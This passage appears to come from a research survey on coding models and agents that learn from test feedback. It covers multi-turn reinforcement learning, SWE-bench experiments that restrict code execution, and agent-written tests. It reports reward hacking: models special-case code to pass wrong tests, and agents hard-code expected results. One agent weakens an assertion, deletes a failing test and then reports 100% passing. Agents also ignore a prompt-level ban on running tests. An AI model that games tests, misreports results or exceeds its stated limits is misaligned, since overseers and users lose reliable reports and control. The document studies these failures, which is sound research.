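Drawing five programs at each turn and keeping the best one helped much more. With this selection, the smaller model scored 50.7% on MBPP after μCode training and 48.5% without it. Most of the benefit came from using the public tests as a filter. The trained model scored 49.8% when it chose among its five programs with the public tests alone, and the verifier added only 0.9 points. There is also some evidence that μCode improved revision. After μCode training, the small model's accuracy kept rising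 over the three turns, while the untrained model and one trained on its own successful conversations barely improved.

The one-step argument implies that a model that could always write the correct program next would have no use for feedback. Feedback matters because real models can't always do this, and a failed attempt can help them find the correct program.

*MURPHY* (2025) builds on this last point. It extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which does without a value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as

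(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

MURPHY samples eight programs for a problem. For each program that fails, it shows the model the test results and samples up to eight revisions. It then passes credit from the revisions back to the programs they revised. In the version that worked best, a program's adjusted reward is the larger of its own reward and the highest adjusted reward among its revisions.

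Suppose one failed program passes 40% of the tests and another passes 60%. One revision of the 40% program passes every test, while no revision of the 60% program passes more than 60%. Ordinary GRPO would favour the 60% program. MURPHY gives the 40% program a reward of 1 and keeps the other's reward at 0.6.

That rule could make a model's first attempts worse, because a wrong first program earns as much reward as a correct one if any of its eight revisions fixes it. MURPHY also uses the same tests for feedback and reward during training, so it lacks RLEF's protection against copied answers, although its evaluation uses hidden tests.

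The models trained on 1,000 problems and then worked in the Reflexion loop described earlier. The table shows the share of problems they solved with their first program and within three, and what share of the initial failures they recovered, calculated as

(score within three − first score) / (100% − first score).

| Model and benchmark | Before: first → within three | Recovered | After MURPHY: first → within three | Recovered |
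|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2% → 46.0% | 14% | 45.5% → 52.2% | 12% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MBPP | 19.9% → 29.6% | 12% | 29.3% → 39.7% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2% → 80.1% | 23% | 79.7% → 86.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5% → 53.9% | 19% | 44.7% → 62.0% | 31% |

*MURPHY* attributes its gains mainly to better revision. This explanation fits the results for Qwen3-1.7B, especially on MBPP, where the first programs hardly changed. But for OLMo-2, nearly all of the improvement was in the first program. The recovery rate is also a weaker measure than the comparison in RLEF, because a fresh attempt would have solved some of the recovered problems.

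Passing credit backwards does seem to matter, though. MURPHY achieved a higher final score than a multi-turn GRPO that gives every program in a conversation the same final reward, for all three models tested and on both benchmarks. Training with this GRPO raised OLMo-2's first-attempt score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 39.0%, but the model then solved only 41.9% of problems within three attempts, fewer than before training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote worse first programs after the same training, but its final score rose to 82.1%.

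Training with feedback can improve a model's first drafts even more than its ability to revise them. *CodingDINO* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces images, using the rendered result as feedback. Without any feedback, the trained model kept 85.4% of its quality on average. This figure may not apply to unit tests, because the feedback was visual.

Other researchers design rewards to protect the quality of the first attempt. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code for graphics processors and ties the reward for the whole conversation to the first program. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a repair agent on real repositories and gives a higher reward for a correct first patch than for one that needed revision.

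### Training on stored attempts

*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-step idea differently, in a method called Cobalt. A reference model first attempts each training problem, writing up to three programs, and Cobalt cuts the resulting conversations into partial ones. The model being trained then receives a problem, some earlier programs and one failing public test, and writes only the next program. Hidden tests determine most of the reward. Because the conversations already exist, training needs only four GPUs.

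The reward for correctness rises in steps, from −0.1 for a program that passes no tests to 0.2 for one that passes at least half and 1 for one that passes them all. In early trials, Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, and the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs.

Cobalt's clearest effect is on revision. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, Qwen3 8B solved 26.8% with its first program after Cobalt training and 34.9% after three revisions. Versions trained with two other multi-turn methods started higher, at 28.4% and 29.1%, but reached only 30.5% and 33.1%. The results for those two methods come from another research group's paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues also applied Cobalt to a copy of Qwen3 8B that they had already fine-tuned on single programs. Its first-attempt score rose by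 1.0 point, and its gain from eight revisions grew from 4.9 points to 7.2.

Unlike Gehring and colleagues, they removed the example tests from the LiveCodeBench problem descriptions. A failure message could therefore give the model new information about the requirement, as well as about what its program had done. The results don't show how much each kind of information contributed.

### When the feedback is wrong

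Chen and colleagues then studied the effect of incorrect visible tests by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems. For the `highest` function, the expected output would become `None` for `[3, 9, 4]` and 9 for an empty list. The other public tests and all the hidden ones stayed correct.

All six models tested did worse after revising than on their first attempt. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision and was at 78.1% after eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, and the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with Cobalt training fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

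The researchers also counted the revisions in which a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test while still passing the correct public tests. Qwen3 8B made 229 such changes before this training and 855 after the fine-tuning and Cobalt. Just over half of the 855 were special-casing, compared with about a third of the 229. Chen and colleagues call all of these changes reward hacking, which is a little harsh because the models could only submit programs and had no way to report a bad test. But the increase shows that a model can learn to follow test messages without learning when to doubt them.

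To remedy this, Chen and colleagues included wrong tests in the training data. They replaced some of the messages in the stored conversations with ones from swapped tests but kept the correct hidden tests for the reward, so a model that obeyed a false message lost reward. The count fell from 855 to 85, and on the problems with swapped tests the model improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions. Its score on LiveCodeBench, where the tests were correct, fell by only half a point. This further supports RLEF's use of separate tests for feedback and reward, because if the swapped tests had also set the reward, training would have taught the model to obey them.

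### Short problems, whole programs

These studies support the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to revise better. RLEF provides the strongest evidence because it compares revisions with an equal number of fresh programs and also replaces the feedback messages with irrelevant ones. MURPHY, Cobalt and *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) report first attempts and revisions separately but lack both controls. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, the best model solved 45.2% of 26 C++ tasks in the first round of tests and 61.5% within two rounds.

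It is also unclear whether training reduces test overfitting. The main results for RLEF, μCode, MURPHY and Cobalt include pass rates on hidden tests but not the matching rates on visible tests, so the gap between the two can't be compared before and after training. These studies also didn't vary the amount of failure detail during training, except for a version of RLEF with none.

The models trained with these four methods had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from RLEF's 70B model. Their tasks were short problems whose tests were usually correct and quick to run. The models also rewrote the whole program at every turn, whereas in a repository an agent's earlier edits stay in the files and a correct change may take dozens of steps.

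## Do agents fix more real repository issues when they can run code?

An agent working in a real repository can run the existing tests, a script that reproduces the bug, or a test it has written, even when the fail-to-pass tests are hidden. Each run takes time and adds output that the model has to read. Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of these runs by forbidding agents to run the project's code.

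### How agents use test runs

The study began with 7,745 public records of attempts at SWE-bench issues, covering four scaffolds and twelve models. Agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. Test runs in the last third of an attempt passed more often than those in the first third. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share of runs that passed rose from 42% to 72%.

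We would expect this if test results were guiding the agents towards a correct fix. But we would also expect it if agents reproduced the bug early, which should produce a failure, and finished by running existing tests, which mostly pass whether or not the fix is right. The records don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Taking execution away

For the controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues used 200 issues, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite (a 300-issue subset) and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. They tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted each issue once at each of five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

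At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left the project's dependencies uninstalled so that most forbidden runs would crash. The agent could still search and read files and run simple Python commands. Two middle levels gave it budgets of one and three points. A test run used one point and a script run used 0.3. A fourth level allowed unlimited runs but asked the agent to consider their cost, and the fifth had no restrictions. The table shows the resolved rate at each level.

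| Agent and subset | Forbidden | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

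The commercial agents' average resolve rate was only 1.25 points higher with unrestricted execution than with none. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and it finished in about half the time. Codex used only 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and 0.9% fewer on Verified.

The budget columns are hard to interpret because the limits were set only in the prompt, and the agents exceeded them. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code started more than six per issue. OpenCode started about 13 on Lite, more than it did with no limit. Its results therefore don't test Lin and colleagues' suggestion that a weak model does best with a single well-chosen run. They have better evidence that test output crowded the model's limited context when execution was unrestricted. In that setting, OpenCode produced a patch for only 50 of the 100 Lite issues, compared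 with 74 under the one-run budget.

### Why execution made so little difference

Part of the explanation is that the commercial agents edited the code only once in 54% to 66% of their attempts, with or without execution. A test can only confirm a correct first edit, so it helps only when the edit is wrong and the test fails.

The agents also did not need execution to find the faulty file. When an agent resolved an issue both with and without execution, it had edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, which is expected because changing the wrong file rarely fixes anything. Even in the failed cases, Claude Code edited a correct file 84.5% of the time without execution and 85.7% with it, and Codex did so 89.1% and 90.9% of the time. Most failures therefore came from what the agents wrote after finding the right file.

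The agents' own checks often missed these mistakes. Among the failed cases in which an agent ran a check after editing, at least one check passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and in all of Codex's. This is weak evidence, because a passing test that was unrelated to the bug would count. Still, it fits the argument by Menet and colleagues that running code can't reveal a requirement that no test covers.

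Between 15% and 34% of the commercial agents' test runs after an edit ended in an environment error, such as a missing module. Execution might have helped more in a sandbox without these errors.

### How firm is the result?

With 100 issues per subset, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's 64% on Lite runs from 54% to 73%. Comparing the two settings issue by issue is more precise, because only the issues whose outcome changed matter. Let b be the number that an agent resolved only without execution, c the number it resolved only with execution, and n the number of comparisons. An approximate 95% interval for the benefit of execution is

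(c − b)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

For the two commercial agents together, b = 16, c = 21 and n = 400, which gives an interval from −1.7 to 4.2 points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because both agents attempted the same issues. Execution may therefore have had no effect, or it may have added about four resolved issues per hundred. Lin and colleagues had decided to call two settings equivalent if they could show the difference was under 5 points, and only Codex on Verified met that standard.

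Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue and got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times, compared with about five times when unrestricted. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified experiment with a version of Claude Code that blocked test commands. This version resolved 63 issues, compared with 67 for the unrestricted agent. On the 84 Verified issues where Claude Code had obeyed the original ban completely, it resolved 61.9% without execution and 66.7% with it. These gaps could also be due to chance, but both are larger than the 1.25-point average, and in both comparisons the agent did better with execution.

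Memorisation could also hide a benefit of running code, because a model that saw the developers' fix during training may be able to write it without running anything. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical for 24% of issues with Claude Code, 14% with OpenCode and 1% with Codex, so the agents weren't mainly reproducing a memorised patch word for word. However, a model can have memorised which function to change, and roughly how, and still write a different patch each time.

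The researchers also note that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the fixes, because Verified is a subset of the older SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public on GitHub. OpenCode also resolved so few issues that a benefit would have been hard to see. A stronger test would repeat the ban using issues newer than the model, or disguised repositories. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to disguise them by changing familiar surface cues without changing the code's behaviour.

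Finally, most of the bugs needed only small fixes. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the median developer fix in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines in one file. Lin and colleagues counted the hunks, or separate blocks of changed lines, in each Verified fix. Claude Code resolved 64 of the 87 issues with one to three hunks when it used execution, and 58 without it. Of the 13 issues with four or more hunks, it resolved 3 with execution and 6 without. Lin and colleagues conclude that execution doesn't become more useful as bugs get more complex, but 13 issues are too few to settle that. The split also shows how much the overall result depends on a few issues.

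Other evidence that agents can often run fewer tests without harm is weaker. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) studied 17 tasks. In one repository, notes for agents warned about the cost of its tests, and agents given the notes ran the full suite less often with no measurable change in success rate. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) varied an agent's tools, and pass rates changed by less than three points. Every version of the agent could still run code, so the result doesn't show how banning code execution would affect pass rates.

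### Giving the agent the official tests

Agents gain more from better tests than from the ability to run tests. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain, which came from giving the system the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides.

TDFlow divides the work among several sub-agents, each a model with its own narrow task and tools. One reads the issue and the failing tests with their error messages, then searches the repository and proposes a patch. The system applies the patch and runs the tests. For each test that still fails, another sub-agent steps through the code with a debugger and writes a report. The first sub-agent uses these reports to propose a new patch to the original code. This continues for up to ten rounds. If no patch passes all the tests, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most tests for the new issue without breaking any existing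 ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow resolved 94.3% of issues with the official tests and 68.0% with tests written by a model. It could run code in both cases, so the ability to run code can't explain the 26-point difference. The debugging reports contributed to the 94.3% score, since TDFlow resolved 87.2% without the debugging sub-agents.

However, the same official tests were used to grade the patches. The 94.3% is therefore a pass rate on visible tests, and it could include patches that work for little beyond the cases those tests check. Three programmers inspected all 800 attempts on Lite and Verified that used the official tests and found seven cases of test hacking, which includes hard-coding the expected results. Han and colleagues counted these as failures. An inspection for hacking would not necessarily catch a genuine but incomplete fix, such as the version of `highest` that still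 got negative numbers wrong. The percentages also leave out 45 Verified issues that TDFlow could not run.

The results with model-written tests avoid this problem because the official tests stayed hidden. Han and colleagues counted a model-written test as valid if it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. TDFlow passed the hidden tests 93.3% of the time when all the model-written tests for an issue were valid, and much less often when none were. Valid tests seem to lead to fixes that pass other tests too. The size of the effect is uncertain because issues clear enough for a model to write only valid tests are probably also easier to fix.

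An agent can have the right test and still fail it. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Lite, Han and colleagues gave the official tests to five systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow passed the tests for 88.8% of the issues it could run, while OpenHands, ExpeRepair and SWE-agent passed them for 48% to 49%. Agentless, which generates up to 40 patches, used the tests to choose among them and reached 61.0%. As with short programs, tests can help even when they are used only to choose among independent attempts.

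### Helping the agent find the right old tests

Developers rarely supply a complete set of tests with a bug report. Most repositories have many regression tests, but it is difficult to find the relevant ones. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, report that the repositories behind SWE-bench Lite and Verified average around 10,000 tests each, and that a full run takes about 24 minutes.

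The TestPrune tool selects a small set of tests for each issue. A language model reads the issue and predicts which functions are suspicious, then picks ten test files that seem likely to exercise them. TestPrune runs the tests in those files and records which lines of the suspicious functions each one reaches. It selects the test that reaches the most lines, removes those lines from the count, and repeats until no remaining test reaches anything new. When several tests tie, it may keep more than one. The final set averages nine tests, which take 52 seconds to run.

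Chen and colleagues gave these tests to two agents that could already run code. They added a tool that runs the selected tests and told each agent to use it at the start and again after writing a patch.

| Agent and subset | Resolved before | Resolved with TestPrune | Newly resolved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 56.7% | 62.0% | 24 issues | 8 issues |
| Trae Agent, Verified | 65.0% | 70.2% | 43 issues | 17 issues |

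Both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.008 and p = 0.001). Better-chosen tests also cut the average cost per issue by 23% for SWE-agent and 8% for Trae Agent.

All the selected tests passed on the original code, so none of them could show directly that the reported bug was fixed, but they helped in other ways. In one issue from the web framework Django, the agent's first patch fixed a complicated kind of database query but broke a simpler one. A selected test exposed this at step 51, and the agent had a correct fix by step 57. Without the selected tests, it didn't notice the damage until step 64, and it ended with a wrong fix after 120 steps. In another Django issue, the agent found the right function from a test's name and used the test's code as a pattern for a script that reproduced the bug.

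The newly failed issues also have a common cause. The selected tests often covered the general area but missed the bug itself, and when these visible tests all passed, the agent stopped looking even though the bug remained.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of tests. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a new instruction about when to run the tests, and they didn't try the same instruction with nine randomly chosen tests. For Agentless, which has no agent loop, they replaced only the regression tests it used to choose among finished patches, and the resolved rate rose by just 1.0 to 1.6 points.

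### Leaving earlier tests in the repository

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* makes a cleaner comparison, in which the only intended difference is whether the repository contains the hidden tests for earlier requests. An agent received a new request in a repository where the code for all the earlier requests was correct. In one condition, the agent could read and run the tests for those earlier requests, and in the other they were absent. The tests for the new behaviour stayed hidden in both.

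With the earlier tests present, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 each completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the new requests. They already completed about 93% to 95% without the tests, so the gain removed more than half of the remaining failures. The gain was about the same whether the agent or human developers had written the earlier code. Two other models also ran both versions, but technical differences between their runs make the results unusable.

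The paper attributes the gain to protection against regressions and to what it calls interface leakage, in which the earlier tests contain names, function signatures and conventions that the next hidden tests depend on. Suppose the next request for `scores.py` is for a function called `lowest` and doesn't mention empty lists. An agent that reads `test_empty_list`, even without running it, will probably make `lowest([])` return `None`, which a hidden test may well require.

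### Permission to run code, or a test worth running

These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Lin and colleagues changed whether an agent could run code, in repositories whose tests mostly missed the reported bug. The other three studies always let the agent run code and changed which tests it had. Tests of existing behaviour added about five points in TestPrune and BOBA. Tests of the new behaviour added far more in TDFlow, but the same tests were used for grading, which inflates the gain by an unknown amount.

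Agents that are allowed to run tests still have to find the useful ones. The unrestricted agents in the experiment by Lin and colleagues could run any relevant regression test, but they had to pick it out from thousands. SWE-agent and Trae Agent could do the same, and both improved when TestPrune selected the tests for them.

It is unclear how much of the benefit of a good test depends on running it, because none of these studies let an agent read the official tests but not run them. On short programs, Maimon and colleagues' models did almost as well with predicted test results as with real ones. Repository code is harder to simulate, so execution may matter more there, but the BOBA result suggests that just reading the tests could account for part of the gain.

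For small bugs like those in SWE-bench, a developer can save money by restricting code execution and expect to lose at most a few resolved issues per hundred, at least with models like the late-2025 ones tested here. Supplying a test of the requirement is probably a better way to get more correct fixes than allowing more runs. Without one, the agent has to write its own, and TDFlow's drop from 94.3% to 68.0% suggests that success can depend heavily on whether that test is right.

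## When do tests the agent wrote itself mislead it?

When an agent writes its own test, a single misreading of the task can spoil both the test and the patch.

### One misreading, two mistakes

*ExecCritic* gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the function for other lists and tests it on one of them. The test passes, so the agent submits a patch that leaves the bug in place. Asking for more tests may not help, because the agent can overlook the empty list in those too.

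A repair agent made much the same mistake on a real Django issue. It added a type check for an argument, but the check ran only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list got through. A test from a separate agent exposed the bug.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls it a common-mode failure when code and tests built from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code or notes. Even then, two copies of one model may misread a task in the same way because of their shared training. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* says that using two differently named models doesn't guarantee independence, since they may share training data.

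How much confidence a passing test justifies depends on how often wrong patches pass it too. Let c be the share of patches that are correct, s the chance that a correct patch passes the test, and w the chance that a wrong one does. The chance that a patch is correct, given that it passed, is

c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·w).

Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches are correct and 90% of those pass the tests it wrote. If only 20% of the wrong patches pass, a pass raises the chance that a patch is correct from 60% to 87%. If 80% of the wrong patches pass because the code and tests share a misreading of the task, a pass raises it only to 63%.

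Results from *FeatureArc*, where agents add a series of features to one codebase, look more like the second case. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, those whose last self-written test passed also passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those whose last one failed. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages that ended with a passing self-written test passed the hidden tests, because agents rarely noticed the errors they had left behind.

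A self-written test can also mislead the agent by rejecting correct code, which the agent may then break to make the test pass. In repositories, this seems to be rarer than tests accepting wrong code. In most of the failures that *TDD-Agent* (2026) analyses, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found the same pattern in SWE-agent's patches. In less than 10% of the failures in *TDD-Agent*, the agent either changed correct code to fit a wrong test or threw out a valid test to fit wrong code. Wrong tests have done more damage on short programs.

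### Wrong expected values on short programs

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem, run the program on the tests, and revise it up to twice. They compared two kinds of feedback. Post-execution feedback gives the verdict on a run, either alone or with the failed test's input, expected output and actual output. In-execution feedback gives an execution trace without the expected output or the verdict, so the model must judge from the task description whether the traced values are right.

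The table shows the share of HumanEval+ problems solved at first and after two rounds of each kind of feedback.

| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own tests, trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
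| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Failure details from the benchmark's tests helped, although those tests also appear to have been used to grade the code. When the details came from the model's own tests, every model ended up worse than it started, and worse than it did with only a pass/fail verdict.

The models usually chose valid inputs but often got the expected outputs wrong. On HumanEval and MBPP, 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct, and only 44% to 59% of the ten-test suites were free of errors. If GPT-4o's errors on HumanEval had fallen at random, about 34% of its suites would have been error-free, but 59% were, so its errors must cluster on certain problems. The model may have misread those problems, or their answers may be hard to work out.

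A correct program always fails a suite that contains a wrong expected output. GPT-4o's first program was wrong on 12% of the HumanEval+ problems, while 41% of its suites contained an error. At least 29% of the problems (41% minus 12%) therefore had a correct program and a faulty suite, so most failures prompted GPT-4o to change code that already worked. Its score fell by only 2.4 points, so it usually didn't break that code.

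In one case, a wrong test led GPT-4o to break correct code. The function `can_arrange` should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote this correctly, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. After seeing the failure, it reinterpreted the task and rewrote the function to match the test. When it saw only the trace, it kept the correct version.

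When GPT-4o wrote twenty tests per problem instead of ten, the share of HumanEval test suites with no errors fell from 59% to 48%, because the extra tests included more difficult edge cases.

On harder problems, the first program is more often wrong, so a failed test more often reflects a real fault. On 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it saw verdicts from its own tests. But none of the other three models improved, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it saw the failure details.

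Chen and colleagues favour in-execution feedback. It raised all four models' scores on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HumanEval+, a gain of 0.6 points means one more problem solved. The evidence is stronger that an execution trace does less harm than a wrong expected output, since the trace contains no requirement that could be false.

Tests that expose a fault and have the right expected output are hard to write, because the unusual inputs that expose faults often have the outputs that are hardest to predict. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured this trade-off on faulty programs that already passed 50% to 95% of their tests. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests from the task description alone, 26% of the inputs exposed the fault and 57% of the expected outputs were right. When the model saw the faulty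 program and tried to make it fail, 40% of the inputs exposed the fault, but only 41% of the expected outputs were right. With either method, only about one test in seven both exposed the fault and had the right expected output.

Prasad and colleagues trained models to write better tests and added two safeguards to the repair loop. The model predicts each expected output eight times and keeps the test only if more than half of the predictions agree. The loop also discards any edit that doesn't make the program pass more of the self-written tests. With both safeguards, the trained 7B model repaired 37.5% of a broader set of faulty programs, compared with 34.4% without the rule for discarding edits and 26.2% without the vote, so wrong expected outputs were the bigger problem. But a vote can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

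Whether the tests helped depended on their quality. On the harder set, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 repaired 32.9% of the programs by criticising its own code without tests. It repaired 22.9% with tests written from the description alone and 45.3% with tests from the trained generator.

### What agents write in real repositories

Agents working in repositories avoid some of this trouble because they often print a result instead of stating what it should be. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 public runs in which six models each attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and a recommendation to test edge cases, but the model decides whether and how to test.

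The last two columns count the statements in the test files that each model wrote. GPT-5.2 wrote too few files for this comparison.

| Model | Issues with a new test file | Resolved | Prints of runtime values | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 8,462 | 2,159 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1,382 | 466 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 9,758 | 1,527 |
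| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 16,885 | 3,115 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 7,709 | 1,529 |

Prints outnumbered assertions by about five to one. In the earlier example, `print(highest([]))` would show the returned value, while `assert highest([]) is None` would check it. A print can't reject correct code, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right, and a misreading can distort that judgement too.

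The table can't show whether writing tests helps, because the models differ in many other ways. So Chen and colleagues reran four of the models on the same issues with changed prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any. The models didn't always comply, but GPT-5.2 went from no test file to at least one on 93.2% of the issues, and DeepSeek stopped writing them on 74.6%.

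| Model | Instruction | Change in issues resolved (of 500) | 95% interval (points) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | −13 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | −9 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

The largest change was 2.6 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. But the intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include a loss of around six points, so the study doesn't prove that their tests were useless. Among the issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. Stopping may have hurt its results, but DeepSeek had written tests more often in the original runs that succeeded, so selecting issues where it had written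 tests makes some loss likely by chance alone.

All four models could still run existing tests and short inline checks, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small effect for running code in general. In both studies, the agents checked their work with whatever tests they could find or write.

### A separate agent for the tests

*ExecCritic* examines whether better tests from a separate agent would improve the patch more. A test agent reads the issue and the original code, without seeing any proposed patch. It submits a test, the exact command to run it, and a short statement of the behaviour being checked, the evidence for that behaviour, and the other interpretations the agent rejected. A program called the harness runs the test on the original code, where it should fail because the bug is still there. The test agent has up to five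 submissions to produce such a test. If none qualifies, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to the official grader.

If a test qualifies, the harness freezes it and runs it on the repair agent's first patch. After a failure, the harness shows the agent up to 6,000 characters of output but not the test's source code. The agent can revise the patch up to five times, and the harness submits the patch as soon as it passes.

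Freezing stops the repair agent from weakening the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that could edit the failing tests it was assigned to fix. It replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another case, it deleted a failing test and then reported that 100% of the rest had passed. But freezing also prevents anyone from correcting a wrong test, so *ExecCritic* lets its repair agent submit a patch that still fails the test if the agent distrusts the test.

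The researchers judged the tests by checking whether each one failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. They call this Base-to-Gold success, and neither agent sees the result. The table shows it alongside the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repair runs. Both versions of the repair agent use Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model.

| Source of the frozen test | Base-to-Gold success | Resolved, untrained repair agent | Resolved, trained repair agent |
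|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the same repair agent, the weak model's tests lowered the score by 3.9 points, while GPT-5.6-sol's tests raised it by 4.1. The official tests raised it by 8.2 points, but they were also used in grading the patches, as with TDFlow.

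Lenient tests can't explain the drop to 57.3%. If a wrong first patch passes a lenient test, the harness submits it, just as it would have without the test. Apart from chance differences between runs, the resolved rate can fall only if a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks the patch. The harness can't screen out such tests, because a test with a wrong expectation can also fail on the original code. The models had the same problem on HumanEval.

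A valid test can redirect an agent that is working in the wrong place. In one issue from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a type containing a comma came out garbled. The repair agent first edited an unrelated parser. After seeing the garbled text in the failed test's output, it found and fixed the right parser within two revisions. The patch also passed the official test, which checked a different kind of type that went through the same code.

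### Rewards for testing and repair

The researchers trained the test agent and the repair agent separately. The test agent first learned to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its Base-to-Gold success from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%.

For the second stage, the researchers ran each test on the original code, on the developers' fix and on up to eight other patches that the official tests had already graded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of wrong patches that fail it.

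| Result for the test agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Test doesn't fail on the original code, or doesn't pass on the developers' fix | 0 |
| Both results right, balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| Both results right, balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| Both results right, balanced accuracy of 100% | 1.0 |

Suppose there are four correct patches and four wrong ones. A test that passes all the correct patches and fails three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and earns a reward of 0.5. If it passes all eight, its balanced accuracy is 50% and it earns 0.2. The scheme therefore gives little reward for a test that distinguishes the original code from the fix but doesn't catch other mistakes. It also halves a positive reward if the agent took over eight more turns than in its shortest attempt at the same issue.

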